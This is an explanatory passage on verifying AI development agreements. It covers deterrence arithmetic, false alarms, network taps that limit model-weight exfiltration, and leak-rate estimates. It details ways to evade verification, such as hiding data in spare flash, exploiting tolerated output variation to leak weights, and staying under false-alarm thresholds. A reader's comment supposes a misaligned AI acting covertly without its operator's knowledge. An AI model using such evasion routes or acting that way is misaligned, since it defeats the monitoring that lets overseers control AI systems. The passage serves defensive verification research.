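A prover could also prepare in private. Cankaya points out that a state can build copies of the verification system, test attacks on them, and would try only those that worked reliably against the real system. The public would not hear about the failed attempts, so a lack of known evasions would be weak evidence that evasion is difficult.

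### The reply from deterrence

Cankaya's answer to evasion in general is that the prover is a covert adversary, who will avoid even a modest risk of discovery. The idea comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If q is the chance of detection, L the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

q × L > G

In the earlier example, one drive among 10,000 is altered. An inspection of 300 drives has a 3% chance of finding it, so the penalty must be at least 33 times the gain. Twelve monthly inspections raise the chance to about 31%, so a penalty of just over three times the gain is enough. If the prover needs to alter 1% of the drives, a single inspection has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and almost any penalty larger than the gain would be enough.

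Other detection methods can raise the overall chance of exposing a violation. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of exposing the same violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. Baker and colleagues describe several methods that do not involve memory, including protected reporting for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They consider these relatively simple and well established, but how well the methods work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 20 people knew about a scheme and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 18%.

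To use a stored model, the prover would also need to do undeclared work on the AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a data centre's declared work with measurements such as its power use. This could expose a violation even if the verifier never found the hidden storage, though they note that the method still has unsolved technical problems.

Deterrence is weaker when the gain is very large. If a government believed that secret AI development would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, there might be no realistic penalty that outweighs a 97% chance of success. The argument is more convincing for violations that bring a limited benefit or that the prover has to repeat many times.

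False alarms are another difficulty. Cankaya acknowledges that a verifier cannot tell from a failed check whether cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray caused it. A reader commenting on the paper argues that the calculation works only if an alarm means cheating. Otherwise, a cheater can stay within the normal range of errors while the verifier learns from repeated false alarms to ignore anomalies. The reader adds that diplomacy alone cannot solve the problem, because the rate of false alarms is a property of the detector.

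Suppose one drive in 1,000 looks wrong for an innocent reason, such as a manufacturer changing its flash supplier mid-production. A sample of 300 would contain 0.3 such drives on average. If the cluster also had one altered drive among 10,000, the same sample would contain an average of 0.03 altered drives. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by ten to one, even though the prover was cheating.

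Careful follow-up could distinguish the two, especially since a drive's capacity is easier to check than the meaning of leftover data. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn what normal errors look like, and agree on a procedure for investigating alarms, though nobody has yet worked out that procedure in detail.

Another reader objects that the calculation assumes a cheater who cares about the consequences of being caught. Governments usually do, but the reader gives the example of a misaligned AI system acting through approved channels without its operator's knowledge. Such a system might not respond to penalties in the same way.

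### What network taps could limit

The second part of the reply is that hidden data has limited value if neither it nor anything made from it can leave the cluster unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network taps to prevent such unnoticed transfers. The taps would fingerprint the traffic and remove most of the opportunities to hide information in it.

By the designers' own estimates, the limit is not yet tight. An AI model's output can differ slightly when a verifier repeats a calculation, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which could carry information. The designers estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take a little over two days to leak.

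That is still a large improvement over having no such check, when the same cluster could in theory send out 1 TB in about 20 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the method behind the estimate, in which a verifier reruns a model's responses with the same random seed and looks for deviations. Cankaya and colleagues report that with this method, less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum could still get out for Qwen3-30B-A3B, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

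This is the best-tested part of the argument about taps, and research on it continues. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies a type of statistical test that lets a monitor check the evidence any number of times without increasing the overall rate of false alarms. That could help with continuous monitoring, where an ordinary test would eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

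If verifiers could reproduce outputs exactly, the largest leak would close. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that this is already possible when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The reader who raised the problem of false alarms also doubted that operators could keep outputs exactly reproducible across every training run and software update. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are normal when running finished models. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder.

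The remaining leaks would be much slower. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep total leakage through physical side channels, such as radio signals and power lines, below kilobits per second, but much harder to reduce it to zero. At one kilobit per second, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 250 years.

Taps restrict incoming data much less than outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on how much hidden information could enter a data centre, because users' requests and files vary too much to predict. The taps would still fingerprint this traffic for later checks, but a verifier cannot rule out that a prover could bring wiped data back in unnoticed.

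The taps also do not prevent hidden work inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues say that the taps address only the removal of results, and that the main remaining risk is secret work whose results are small enough for a slow channel. A terabyte-sized model can produce an answer of only a few hundred bytes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks on how the chips are used.

For the same reason, taps cannot fully make up for a gap in the wipe, since data in spare flash need not move.

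The components of the tap design are more mature than the complete system. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt, according to Cankaya. Researchers at Rice University have built a network switch that removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing. Cankaya and colleagues combine these functions in a gateway that neither side has to trust completely, but they have tested it only as a software simulation running at about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is around 2,600 times faster.

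The arrangement also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could probably get around network taps and similar devices until research makes substantial progress, and note that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough for a representative first demonstration of the gateway, at roughly the cost of a small engineering team for a few months.
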